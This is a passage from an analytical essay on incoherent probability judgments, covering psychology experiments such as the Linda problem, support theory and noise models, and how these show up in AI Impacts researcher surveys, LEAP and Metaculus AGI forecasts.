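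The two averages for the diplomatic break differ by a factor of more than three, but both are so small that the gap would barely affect the measures in the previous section. The arbitrage metric of Paleka and colleagues is about 0.001, a tenth of their threshold for a failed check. For questions about rare AI disasters, a checker should probably also look at the ratio between the two probabilities.

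### Why a longer story can seem likelier

Tversky and Kahneman argue that people rarely work through all the ways an event could happen. Instead, people judge how well an outcome fits what they know, or how easily they can see one thing leading to another. They find it hard to imagine the superpowers breaking off relations for no particular reason. An invasion of Poland would be a reason, and because a break seems likely after an invasion, people raise their estimate of the chance that both will happen.

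In their best-known example, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Of 142 students, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller.

Another of their experiments varied the link between the two events. Students read about Mr. F., whom researchers had picked at random for a health survey. Asked which was more probable, 58% chose "has had one or more heart attacks and is over 55" over "has had one or more heart attacks". When Tversky and Kahneman replaced Mr. F.'s age with that of another man, Mr. G., only 29% chose the combination over Mr. F. having had a heart attack.

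People rank some nested events consistently but not others. Tversky and Kahneman asked 96 students to rank predictions about a runner by likelihood. The runner's best mile that season was 4:06. Nobody ranked a mile under 4:00 above a mile under 4:06, but 76% ranked "a second half-mile under 1:55 and a mile under 4:00" above one of its two parts.

None of these experiments involved AI, so applying their results to AI forecasts is an inference. Benchmark thresholds resemble the two mile times, and people who see them side by side will probably keep their probabilities in order. People are more likely to be inconsistent about scenarios. Someone might give "AI systems take over most AI research and a lab then builds AGI by 2032" a higher probability than "a lab builds AGI by 2032", particularly if they answer the two questions months apart.

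### Did people misread the question?

People who fail the Linda problem may be reading "Linda is a bank teller" as "Linda is a bank teller and not a feminist," because it appears alongside the statement that she is both. Under that reading, they can rate "bank teller and feminist" as more probable without breaking any rule of probability.

Tversky and Kahneman tested this in several ways. They reworded the simpler statement as "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% of students still rated the combination more probable. They also asked physicians to rank symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them. On average, 91% ranked a combination of a typical and an untypical symptom above the untypical one alone. They then asked 62 of the physicians how they had understood the task, and 60 said they had taken each symptom to be one of those the patient had,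 not the only one.

The word "probability" might also mislead people, since in ordinary speech "probable" can mean little more than "plausible". So Tversky and Kahneman offered students a $25 bet without using the word. The experimenters would take a die with four green faces and two red ones and roll it 20 times. Students won if the sequence they had picked came up on successive rolls. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green in front, which can't come up unless the shorter one does. Among students playing for real money, 65% picked the longer sequence, presumably because its mix of colors looked more like the die's.

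*Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) discusses a related argument by the psychologists Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer, that people handle frequencies well and single-case probabilities badly. Costello and Watts report that asking how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description typically cuts the error rate from over 80% to between 20% and 40%. Tversky and Kahneman had a similar result with the health survey. The error rate was 65% when they asked for percentages, 25% when they asked about 100 men, and 11% when students also had to say first how many of the 100 were over 55.

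Misreading and awkward wording therefore seem to explain some of the very high error rates, but not all of the errors. They explain the Istanbul result especially poorly, because those forecasters never saw the second question and so had no reason to read the first in an unusual way.

### Splitting an event into parts

Probabilities also change when a question names the different forms that an event could take. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, argue that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. In their theory, each description has a certain amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of a hypothesis is

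support for the hypothesis / (support for the hypothesis + support for the alternative).

Suppose "someone steals a leading AI model by 2028" has a support of 3 and "nobody does" has a support of 7, so people judge the probability of a theft to be 30%. If the question is reworded to "a foreign government, a criminal group, an employee or someone else steals a leading AI model", people think of thieves they had not considered. The support might rise to 4.5, which makes the probability 4.5/11.5, or about 39%. Listing the ways a theft could fail to happen would lower the judged probability.

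With only two hypotheses, the formula requires the probabilities to add up to 100%. Tversky and Koehler found this in their experiments, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 100% in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*.

People's probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, note that when people give each part of an event its own probability, the total almost always exceeds their probability for the whole event. When people give one probability to a description that lists the parts, likely examples tend to raise it and unlikely ones tend to lower it.

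In AI forecasts, the first pattern would mean that the probabilities of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and "another company" being first to AGI add up to more than the probability that any company gets there. The second could lead people to give a broad event too low a probability. They might think "AGI by 2035, through a computer copy of a human brain or any other route" is less likely than "AGI by 2035", because the example directs their attention to an improbable route.

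### Drifting towards equal shares

The number of options listed can also influence the answers. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people's probabilities are biased towards an equal share for every option. They suggest that people start by treating all options as equally likely and then adjust too little for what they know. Psychologists call this bias partition dependence, because the answers depend on how the question divides up the possibilities.

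*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models this as a weighted average of a person's support for an option and an equal share. If w is the weight on the person's own view and there are n options, then

stated probability = w × own view + (1 − w)/n.

Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 60% chance of arriving before 2040, and the weight w on that belief is 0.7. One survey offers four options: before 2030, 2030–2034, 2035–2039, and 2040 or later. Splitting the probability equally among them would put 75% before 2040, so the person's answers for the first three options add up to 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 75% = 64.5%. A second survey offers before 2040, 2040–2059, 2060–2079, and 2080 or later. An equal split now puts only 25% before 2040, so the person's answer for the first option is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 25% = 49.5%. The two surveys get answers 15 points apart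 from the same belief. Each survey's answers still add up to 100%, so the inconsistency shows only when the surveys are compared.

Sometimes the wording of a question alone suggests the options. In earlier work by Fox and Rottenstreich, some people judged how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the next week, which suggests two possibilities, yes and no. Others judged how likely it was that the hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven. The answers tended towards one half in the first case and one seventh in the second.

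*Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated four of the Fox and Rottenstreich studies. The replication had 603 participants in the US, according to Peer Community In, which reviewed it. It found support for the effect, though the effect depended more on context than Ding and Feldman had expected. Assuming a fixed pull towards equal shares in every AI survey would therefore be risky, though surveys of AI researchers have found large framing effects.

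### Deadlines that make little difference

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran large forecasting tournaments, describes an experiment by Barbara Mellers. One group estimated the chance that the Assad regime in Syria would fall within three months, and another group estimated the chance for six months. Kahneman had predicted that the deadline would make no difference, because people would instead answer an easier question about how strong the case for a collapse seemed. He was almost exactly right about ordinary forecasters, who gave 40% for three months and 41% for six. Superforecasters, the best performers in the tournaments, gave 15% and 24%.

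If the regime had a 40% chance of falling in each three-month period, the chance over six months would be 1 − 0.6² = 64%. The ordinary forecasters' 41% makes sense only if a regime that survived the first three months had less than a 2% chance of falling in the next three. By the same calculation, the superforecasters' 15% for three months would give about 28% for six, so their 24% is at least reasonable.

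Both pairs of answers would still pass a consistency check, because the later deadline has the higher probability in each. A similar pattern in AI forecasts would be nearly equal probabilities of AGI by 2030 and by 2040 when separate groups answer, or when one person answers at different times. People who see both dates together would presumably space their answers further apart. If the typical answers are as close as 40% and 41%, even slight random variation will put many individual pairs in the wrong order.

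### Random error as an alternative explanation

In the explanations so far, people judge stories, descriptions or lists and don't follow the rules of probability. Costello and Watts propose that people do follow the rules, but make random errors. In their model, a person estimates a probability by recalling past cases and counting those in which the event happened. For each case, there is a chance d of misreading it, whether the event happened or not. If the event happened in a proportion P of the cases, the average estimate is

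(1 − 2d)P + d.

When d, the chance of misreading each case, is 10%, the average estimate is 14% for an event that happened in 5% of cases and 86% for one that happened in 95%. Random errors move estimates towards 50% because a rare event has many more non-occurrences to misread than occurrences.

This model reproduces much of what support theory describes. When a person estimates each of n mutually exclusive parts separately, every estimate includes its own d, so the total exceeds the estimate for the whole by (n − 1)d on average. The estimates for an event and its opposite still average a total of 100%.

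The model also produces conjunction fallacies. If a combination is almost as likely as one of its parts, random variation will sometimes make people rate the combination higher. This should happen at most half the time, even when the two are equally likely. The 85% rate in the Linda experiment is well above that limit. Costello and Watts argue that confusing features of the task inflated it, and that better-controlled experiments find rates between 10% and 50%.

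The Istanbul averages are harder for the simple model to explain. It allows individuals to rate a combination as more probable than one of its parts, but the average estimate for the combination cannot be higher than the average for the part. The model also implies that no event can have an average estimate below the error rate, d. Costello and Watts estimated d at about 25% in one of their experiments, while the typical answers in Istanbul were below 1%, so d must at least vary greatly between tasks. In *Noisy probability, the conjunction fallacy, and rationality*, Crupi and Tentori (2016) also dispute the model's account of the conjunction fallacy, citing later experiments.

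According to Zhu and colleagues, Costello and Watts have since extended the model by assuming that people misread combinations of events more often than single events. This pulls the average estimate for an unlikely combination further towards 50% than the averages for its parts, so it can end up higher than the average for one of them. The change makes the model more realistic, but also adds another number that can be adjusted to fit awkward results.

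### A sum that should average zero

The best evidence for the noise model comes from a test in which the errors ought to cancel. People estimate the probabilities of A, of B, of both, and of at least one. The AndOr check of Paleka and colleagues, rearranged, requires that

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

In the simple noise model, each of the four estimates contains an extra d. Two of these are added and two subtracted, so they cancel, leaving (1 − 2d) times a sum that is already zero. Suppose the error-free probabilities are 70%, 60%, 42% and 88%, and d is 10%. The average estimates are then 66%, 58%, 43.6% and 80.4%. All four are wrong, but the first two still add up to 124%, and so do the last two.

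If a good story raises the estimate that both events happen, there is no obvious reason why the estimate for at least one should fall by the same amount. Raising the 42% to 65% and leaving the other estimates unchanged would make the sum −23 points.

Costello and Watts tested this with 83 people, who judged 12 pairs of weather events in Ireland, such as "cloudy" and "cold". The sum, which should be zero, averaged 0.66 points on a 100-point scale, even though people committed the conjunction fallacy in 49% of cases. In a second experiment with 66 people, the sum averaged −3.9. This is a weaker match, roughly three standard errors from zero assuming the 594 sums are independent. Costello and Watts pooled these results with those for a different sum that should also be zero and had averaged 3.8, which brought the overall average to −0.01.

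The second experiment also included sums in which the errors should not cancel out. Sums with one d left over averaged 25 points, and sums with two averaged 51, close to the doubling the model implies. People with a higher estimated d also committed more conjunction fallacies (correlation 0.57).

These results count against the idea that stories drive most judgments about the weather, but they don't prove that people use probability theory. A crude averaging rule also makes the sum zero. If people place "both" a quarter of the way up from the probability of the less likely event to that of the likelier one, and "at least one" three quarters of the way up, the two answers always add up to P(A) + P(B). The correlation is better evidence against averaging. In the leading averaging model, random error hides conjunction fallacies more often than it causes them, so more error-prone people should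 have committed fewer.

Anyone could run the same test on pairs of AI milestones, as long as they averaged the sum over many answers. Individual sums in the first weather experiment had a standard deviation of 27 points, so most people would fail the AndOr check even if the average were zero. If the average were clearly negative for milestones that make a good story together, and near zero for unrelated ones, that would suggest stories were distorting the forecasts.

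### Hedging from a small sample

Zhu and colleagues explain the pull towards 50% without assuming that people misread anything. In their model, the Bayesian sampler, a person recalls or imagines N cases and counts those in which the event happens. They then allow for the smallness of the sample by adding β imaginary cases on each side:

estimate = (cases with the event + β) / (N + 2β).

If β is 1, someone who imagines ten futures and finds AGI by 2030 in none of them would answer 1/12, or about 8%. This is more sensible than answering zero from only ten imagined futures. Hedging this way makes estimates more accurate on average when the hedge suits the events. But people apply the same hedge to every question, whether about one event or a combination, which makes their answers incoherent as a set.

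On average, the sampler gives the same results as the noise model for single events and combinations, with d equal to β/(N + 2β), so the sum above cannot distinguish the two models, though conditional probabilities can.

Suppose two AI milestones each happen in 10% of the futures a person could imagine, and both happen in 8%, so the second happens in 80% of the futures that contain the first. Under the noise model with d at 10%, the person correctly reads the first milestone as happening in 9% of futures and wrongly reads it as happening in another 9%. Half the futures they count therefore don't contain the first milestone, and their conditional estimate averages 43%. Under the sampler, the person imagines only futures in which the first milestone happens, then hedges the 80% down to 74%. A forecasting platform with conditional questions could look for this difference between the two estimates.

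Zhu and colleagues tested the sampler and the noise model on 59 students' probability judgments about two pairs of closely related weather words, "icy" and "frosty", and "normal" and "typical". For each pair, they computed four sums involving conditional probabilities, all of which should average zero under the noise model. Seven of the eight sums differed from zero, in the directions the sampler implies. The sampler was the best fit to the average answers of 40 students, and the noise model was the best fit for 18.

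A second experiment, with 84 students and more loosely related words, was less decisive. The sampler fitted the average answers of more students than the noise model did, but the noise model better fitted the spread of individual answers if people could draw samples of 24 or more. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the noise model could match the sampler's averages if it treated conditional questions differently. Their results are therefore better evidence about how people judge conditional probabilities than about whether the pull towards 50% comes from error or from hedging.

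Neither basic model explains why listing unlikely examples can lower an estimate. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people start from the examples in the question and then imagine similar cases. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) develops a version in which each imagined case depends on the one before.

Under both basic models, estimates in a family of AI forecasts would be too high for unlikely milestones and too low for likely ones. Individuals would sometimes give the narrower of two nested milestones the higher probability, mostly when the two were about equally likely, but the average over a large crowd would not. Tversky and Kahneman doubted that people hold coherent beliefs underneath their errors, and suspected that "incoherence is more than skin deep". If a large crowd's average forecast gave a detailed AI scenario a higher probability than the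 outcome alone, as the forecasters in Istanbul did with the invasion of Poland, simple random error could not explain it.

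## Surveys of AI researchers

In October 2023, AI Impacts asked some AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. Doing every task seems to include doing every occupation, so it should take at least as long to achieve. But the group asked about tasks forecast a date 69 years earlier than the group asked about occupations. As in the Istanbul experiment, each group saw only one version of the question.

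### How the survey worked

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports a survey of researchers who had published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. Grace and colleagues emailed about 20,000 of them, offering each $50 to take part, and 2,778 responded, or 15% of those with working addresses. The invitation was vague about the topic so that people with strong views on AI would not be especially likely to reply. To keep the survey short, Grace and colleagues gave most questions to only a random subset of respondents.

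Everyone who received a question about timing gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half the researchers worked from fixed probabilities, stating how many years it would take for the milestone to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The other half worked from fixed years, stating the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. (The question about every task used 40 years instead of 50. This was a slip in the first survey, which AI Impacts kept so that the results would stay comparable.)

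Each researcher's answers gave only three points, so Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to them to get a probability for every year. They then averaged the curves, and their "50% date" is the year in which the average reaches 50%. The average may not match any researcher's own view. For example, if one researcher gives a milestone a 90% chance by 2050 and another gives it 10%, the average is 50%.

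### Every task and every occupation

The survey defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It defined full automation of labor (FAOL) as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The instructions for both questions were to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption."

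A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as examining patients, planning operations and carrying them out. If machines can do all of these better and more cheaply, they can do the surgeon's job, and the same goes for every other job. HLMI therefore implies FAOL, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI and be at least as likely by any given year. The definition's history supports this reading. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) based HLMI on an earlier survey's question about machines that could do most human professions, and deliberately made it more demanding.

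All three surveys that AI Impacts has published show the opposite order.

| Survey | 10% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of FAOL | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 |

Two papers give different dates for the 2016 survey's forecast of full automation of labor (FAOL). The original paper gives 122 years, which means 2138. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the 2023 results, gives 2136, probably because the original paper's abstract rounds 122 years to 120.

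The order was the same in different parts of the world. In 2016, researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates put HLMI 30 years away and FAOL 104 years away, while those who had studied in North America put them 74 and 169 years away.

The average forecast gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. Adamczewski (2024) recalculated the curves in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found that the average for FAOL does not reach 20% until 2051. These forecasts conflict because HLMI is the stricter milestone, so it should not be more likely than FAOL by the same date.

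Adamczewski also published the answers as the researchers gave them, before any curve-fitting. These are from the researchers who worked from fixed years:

| Time allowed | HLMI, mean | FAOL, mean | HLMI, median | FAOL, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 18.3% | 6.0% | 10% | 0% |
| 20 years | 34.7% | 12.3% | 30% | 2% |
| 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 54.6% | 24.7% | 50% | 10% |

In the last row, FAOL has ten extra years but less than half the probability. At 20 years, the two means are 22.4 percentage points apart in the wrong order. If both came from one forecaster, the arbitrage profit would be 0.112, and the arbitrage metric of Paleka and colleagues would be about 0.075, more than seven times their threshold for a failed check.

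### What the gap shows about individuals

AI Impacts put the two questions to different researchers, so the gap between the answers does not show that any individual researcher was inconsistent. Each of them could have answered coherently if asked both questions.

Because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, we can still draw a weaker conclusion. Suppose each researcher has one probability they would give if they saw only the HLMI question and another they would give if they saw only the FAOL question. At 20 years, the first is about 22 points higher on average. The difference for any one person can be at most 100 points, so, allowing for sampling error, at least 22% of researchers would give HLMI the higher probability. This shows how much answers depend on the question, but it provides little evidence of what researchers would defend after reflection, because someone who saw both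 questions might notice the connection and change one of the answers.

Grace and colleagues found that 196 people, about 7% of the total, directly contradicted themselves by giving at least one milestone a probability that fell as the deadline moved later. They treated these answers as errors and removed them. Seven of the 196 had also given fixed-years answers that added up to 100%, which suggests that they were estimating the chance of the milestone arriving in each separate period. Removing the answers was sensible if the goal was to learn when researchers expect the milestones, but it makes the published curves look more coherent than the replies were.

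Another possible contradiction is in the 2016 results, where the same block of questions covered both single occupations and all occupations. Researchers who had studied in Asia put the automation of AI research 109 years away and the automation of every job 104 years away, even though AI research is one of the jobs. If each person's fitted curve for AI research had reached every probability no later than their curve for all jobs, the averages would be in that order too. So either at least one person's curves were in the wrong order, or some people answered only one of the questions. The evidence is weak because only 97 people from all regions answered the question about every job, and the curve-fitting could have caused a five-year difference.

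### Possible explanations for the gap

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why the dates are so far apart, but one of several explanations they suggest is that people understand "task" narrowly. The survey also asked about 39 specific tasks, such as folding laundry and fixing a security flaw in an open-source project, and researchers gave all but six of them at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. A job also involves deciding what needs doing and dealing with whatever goes wrong. Someone who thinks of tasks this narrowly can consistently expect machines to do every task long before they can do every job.

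This is a reasonable way to use the word, but it fits poorly with a definition that covers *every* task. Human workers decide what needs doing, so that seems to count as a task too. The size of the gap is also a problem, because anyone who accepted both average forecasts would have to expect several decades in which machines beat people at each part of every job but nobody can build a machine that does the whole job.

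Grace and colleagues suspected, from testing the questions on volunteers, that some people think of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. Other answers in the survey count against this as the main reason. Before dating FAOL, researchers named an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automatable. The most common category was computer and mathematical jobs, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare had 56 and management 49. In 2016, researchers in every region expected truck driving to be automatable in 10 to 13 years and AI research in at least 80. Researchers evidently thought that intellectual jobs would be the last to be automatable.

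Respondents may also have dated FAOL by when employers would replace their workers. The phrase "full automation of labor" suggests this reading, and even a specialist paper, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, contrary to the survey's instruction. But the questions about single occupations used the same definition of "fully automatable", and the dates for truck drivers and retail salespeople were not especially late. If most respondents had been thinking about adoption, the expected delay in adoption should have pushed those dates back too.

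Only the HLMI questions included the instruction to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so researchers who expected a catastrophe could have given FAOL a lower probability and still been coherent. Suppose a disruption would rule out FAOL, and that without one FAOL is exactly as likely as HLMI. To explain why the raw answers give a 20-year probability of 34.7% for HLMI but 12.3% for FAOL, the chance of a disruption in that period would have to be 1 − 12.3/34.7, or about 65%. If FAOL is likelier than HLMI when science continues, as it should be, the chance would have to be even higher. The same calculation for the ten-year answers gives 67%, so almost all of the danger would have to fall in the first decade. It is hard to believe that AI researchers in 2023 typically thought this.

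The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before giving a date for FAOL, researchers gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for an occupation they had named as one of the last to become automatable. Because FAOL arrives when the last occupation becomes automatable, they had already largely worked out their answer from the hardest case they could think of. The HLMI question did not ask anyone to name the hardest task. Laboratory experiments similarly found that people gave more weight to possibilities that a question spelled out.

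Changes between the 2022 and 2023 surveys fit this account. Among researchers given fixed probabilities, the average 50% date for FAOL, excluding extreme answers, moved about 38 years closer. That shift was more like those for the hardest jobs (32 years for the last occupation and 22 for AI researchers) than those for surgeons (6 years), retail salespeople (3 years), and truck drivers (almost none). This evidence is only suggestive, because distant dates tend to move further than near ones whatever the reason. A future survey could test the idea by asking a random half of the HLMI group to name the hardest task first.

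### How much the analysis matters

The last possible explanation is the curve-fitting. Researchers who were given fixed years made no estimates for dates after 2073, so for them the part of the curve from there to 2116 is extrapolation. A gamma curve also always approaches 100%, so it cannot represent the belief that machines may never do every job. The FAOL date has moved from 2138 to 2164 to 2116 over three surveys, which is too unstable for a precise forecast.

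The gap already appears in the raw answers about the next 10 and 20 years, so extrapolation did not create it. It also appears among researchers who were given fixed probabilities and could name any year. According to Adamczewski, their median answers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years and FAOL a 50% chance within 70 years. They gave HLMI a 90% chance within 50 years, but FAOL only slightly more than 10%.

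Adamczewski tested several other choices. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it often misses one of a researcher's three points. One person gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%. But replacing the gamma with curves that pass exactly through all three points barely changed the average forecast, because most of the original fits were acceptable.

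The choice between mean and median matters far more. For every milestone that Adamczewski plotted, the median forecast starts out lower than the mean and later overtakes it. The reason is clearest for FAOL, where the individual forecasts for 2080 or 2100 form two clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. The mean passes 50% early in the next century largely because about half of the researchers think FAOL will almost certainly have happened by then and many of the rest think it almost certainly won't have. Saying that researchers give FAOL an even chance by 2116 therefore describes their disagreement poorly.

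Adamczewski recommends combining the HLMI and FAOL answers, with equal weight on each, and taking the median. The combined forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The argument for combining them is practical, because papers that report these results usually omit FAOL. Of 20 papers that cited the 2023 survey, seven reported at least one of the two results; six of these gave only HLMI and one gave both. Most readers of those papers would not learn that a slightly different question had moved the date by 69 years.

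Combining the answers is similar to projection, which would change the mean 20-year probability to 23.5% for both milestones. But projection is certain to help only if the milestones are nested. If many researchers understood "task" narrowly, the combined date of 2073 mixes answers to two different questions and is not a forecast for either. Reporting both dates and the conflict between them would be more informative than reporting only the combined date. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that combining the answers is an improvement.

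In the survey's third approach, researchers estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. Assuming a constant rate of progress, Grace and colleagues calculated a median of 19 more years to reach human level. That is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. It gives some support to the earlier date, but reaching human level in one area of AI is much easier than doing every task.

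### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

Researchers given fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those given fixed years put it 34 years away. This difference is a framing effect, meaning that it comes from the format of the question. It is easier to interpret than the gap between HLMI and FAOL because both groups read the same definition of the same milestone, so it can't be explained by the meaning of "task" or by a clause that only one group saw.

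The effect appears in the raw answers as well as the fitted curves. The fixed-probabilities group gave a median of 20 years for a 50% chance of HLMI, while the fixed-years group gave a median probability of 30% at 20 years and 50% at 40 years. The effect was also large for individual jobs. The median researcher in the fixed-years group gave a 50% chance that retail sales work would be automated by 2043, while about 85% of the fixed-probabilities group gave a 50% date of 2043 or earlier.

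It is unclear why this happens. Psychologists have found in the laboratory that people tend towards giving each option an equal share of the probability, but this would bring the two groups' answers closer together. The fixed-years question about HLMI divides the future into four periods: the first 10 years, the next 10, the 20 after that, and everything later. An equal split would put 50% within 20 years, which is what the other group said. Some of the difference may arise because people who doubt HLMI will ever arrive can express this more easily in the fixed-years version, by giving every year a low probability. In the fixed-probabilities version, they have to name a year in which the chance reaches 90% or write "never", as a few did.

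Grace and colleagues had already seen the effect in 2016, and noted that earlier research on forecasting had found it too, without establishing which format gives more accurate answers. AI Impacts therefore uses both and gives them equal weight. This is a sensible compromise, but it makes the headline date depend on a choice about format. The two groups' estimates differ by 17 years, which is more than the 13 years by which the combined HLMI date moved between 2022 and 2023. That shift is still informative, because AI Impacts used the same mix of formats in both surveys, and even the later of the two 2023 estimates (34 years) was shorter than the combined estimate from 2022 (37 years).

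Question format can affect answers much more than this. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates estimated the risk that AI poses to human existence. Two ways of asking the question produced answers nearly six orders of magnitude apart, and people who had seen example odds for rare events gave the far lower estimates. AI researchers have more practice with numbers and may be less easily swayed.

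### Unsolved mathematics

One of the 39 tasks was to choose an open mathematical problem from a list of old and difficult ones, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and solve it without further human input. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize. The average forecast gave machines a 50% chance of doing this task within 27 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI, even though HLMI requires machines to do every task, including this one.

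A machine that beats human workers at every task would not strictly have to be able to solve long-standing mathematical problems. It should be able to, since mathematicians sometimes do, but machines could be better at mathematics than any person and still be unable to solve any problem on the list. The evidence for a reversal is also weaker than for FAOL, since the gap is only three years and each task had only about 250 estimates. Still, the result suggests that people who gave dates for "every task" were not thinking about the hardest ones, which fits the explanation based on question order.

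In November 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, with guidance from the mathematician Levent Alpöge. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Because Alpöge guided the approach, the proof may not meet the survey's condition about human input. But it came only three years after the survey and before HLMI, so the forecast of 27 years now looks much too long, and the order in the average forecasts looks wrong.

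### A reversal in the questions about extinction

Answers to the survey's questions about human extinction show a similar reversal, which has received less attention. One group of researchers gave the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. Another group gave the probability that this will happen because humans are unable to control future advanced AI systems. Loss of control is one way AI advances could cause this outcome, so the second probability should be no higher than the first. In 2023, the mean was 16.2% for the first question and 19.4% for the second, and the medians were 5% and 10%.

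The answers to these two questions fail a coherence check, though Grace and colleagues' description of them as mostly consistent is fair if the aim is to learn whether researchers take the risk seriously. The means are about three points apart, which is roughly 2.7 standard errors with 1,321 and 661 answers. The 2022 survey had the same order (15.7% and 20.5%), with far fewer answers. Random error should not reverse the averages of large groups. The result looks more like the Istanbul one, where naming a cause made the outcome seem more likely.

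A third group estimated the probability of extinction from AI advances within the next 100 years. Their mean was 14.4%, below the 16.2% for extinction at any time, so these two estimates were in the right order.

### Newer surveys

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024. Grace (2025) wrote in *FAQ* in October that the results were coming soon. That post was still the newest on the AI Impacts blog in May 2026, so the 2023 figures remain the latest in the series. If the new survey has the same design, it can show whether the gap between HLMI and FAOL has persisted. Finding out how many respondents contradict themselves would require asking the same people both questions.

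More recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of experts, skilled forecasters and the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers from April and May 2026. The survey defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, assuming they do, expected it in 2050.

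Together, these answers imply a chance of about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050, which is approximate because it multiplies two medians. AI Impacts found a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. HLMI is in most respects harder than the LEAP milestone, so the stricter milestone again has the higher probability. The most likely reason here is that the two groups of experts disagree. The panelists may also expect their colleagues to be slow to agree that AGI has arrived.

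An earlier LEAP question shows how a checker can go wrong by treating a percentage as a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute described a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario for AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would then choose each as the best match. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may think the candidate is almost certain to win. One of the report's authors at first defended the wording, arguing that the question relied on the wisdom of crowds. The institute later changed its report and *Introducing LEAP* (2025) to describe the 23% as a share of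 panelists.

The same author also argued that it is "reasonably disputed" whether all tasks and all occupations are equivalent. This is the main defense of the AI Impacts results against the charge of incoherence.

Checking whether the three LEAP answers add up to 100% would not have exposed the mistake, because vote shares also add up to 100%. Comparing the answers with other forecasts could have produced a false alarm. Suppose an expert is sure that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid, and gives a 1% chance to a milestone that must happen in the rapid scenario. The 23% would contradict the 1% if it were read as a probability, even though the expert's answers are consistent.

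## Metaculus: when the AGI questions disagree

Many of the AGI dates that people quote come from two Metaculus questions, one about when the first "weakly general" AI system will arrive and the other about when the first "general" one will. In 2026, Metaculus counted about 1,800 forecasters on the first and 1,900 on the second. A third question, with only 357 forecasters, is about how many months will pass between weak AGI and superintelligence. Readers have complained more than once that the three answers contradict each other, but their complaint relies on subtracting one median from another, which isn't a valid test.

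### What the two questions require

Each of the two main questions has four requirements, which *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* reproduces.

| | Weakly general | General |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes images and audio |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Score 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | Score at least 75% on every subject in a broad question-and-answer dataset, and 90% on average |
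| Mathematics or coding | Reach the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in the coding benchmark APPS at the first attempt |
| Games or robotics | Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions |

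In a Turing test, human judges talk to a machine and a person and try to tell which is which. In the adversarial version, the judges ask questions designed to expose the machine. A Winograd schema is a sentence containing a pronoun whose referent readers can identify only by using common sense, as in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big".

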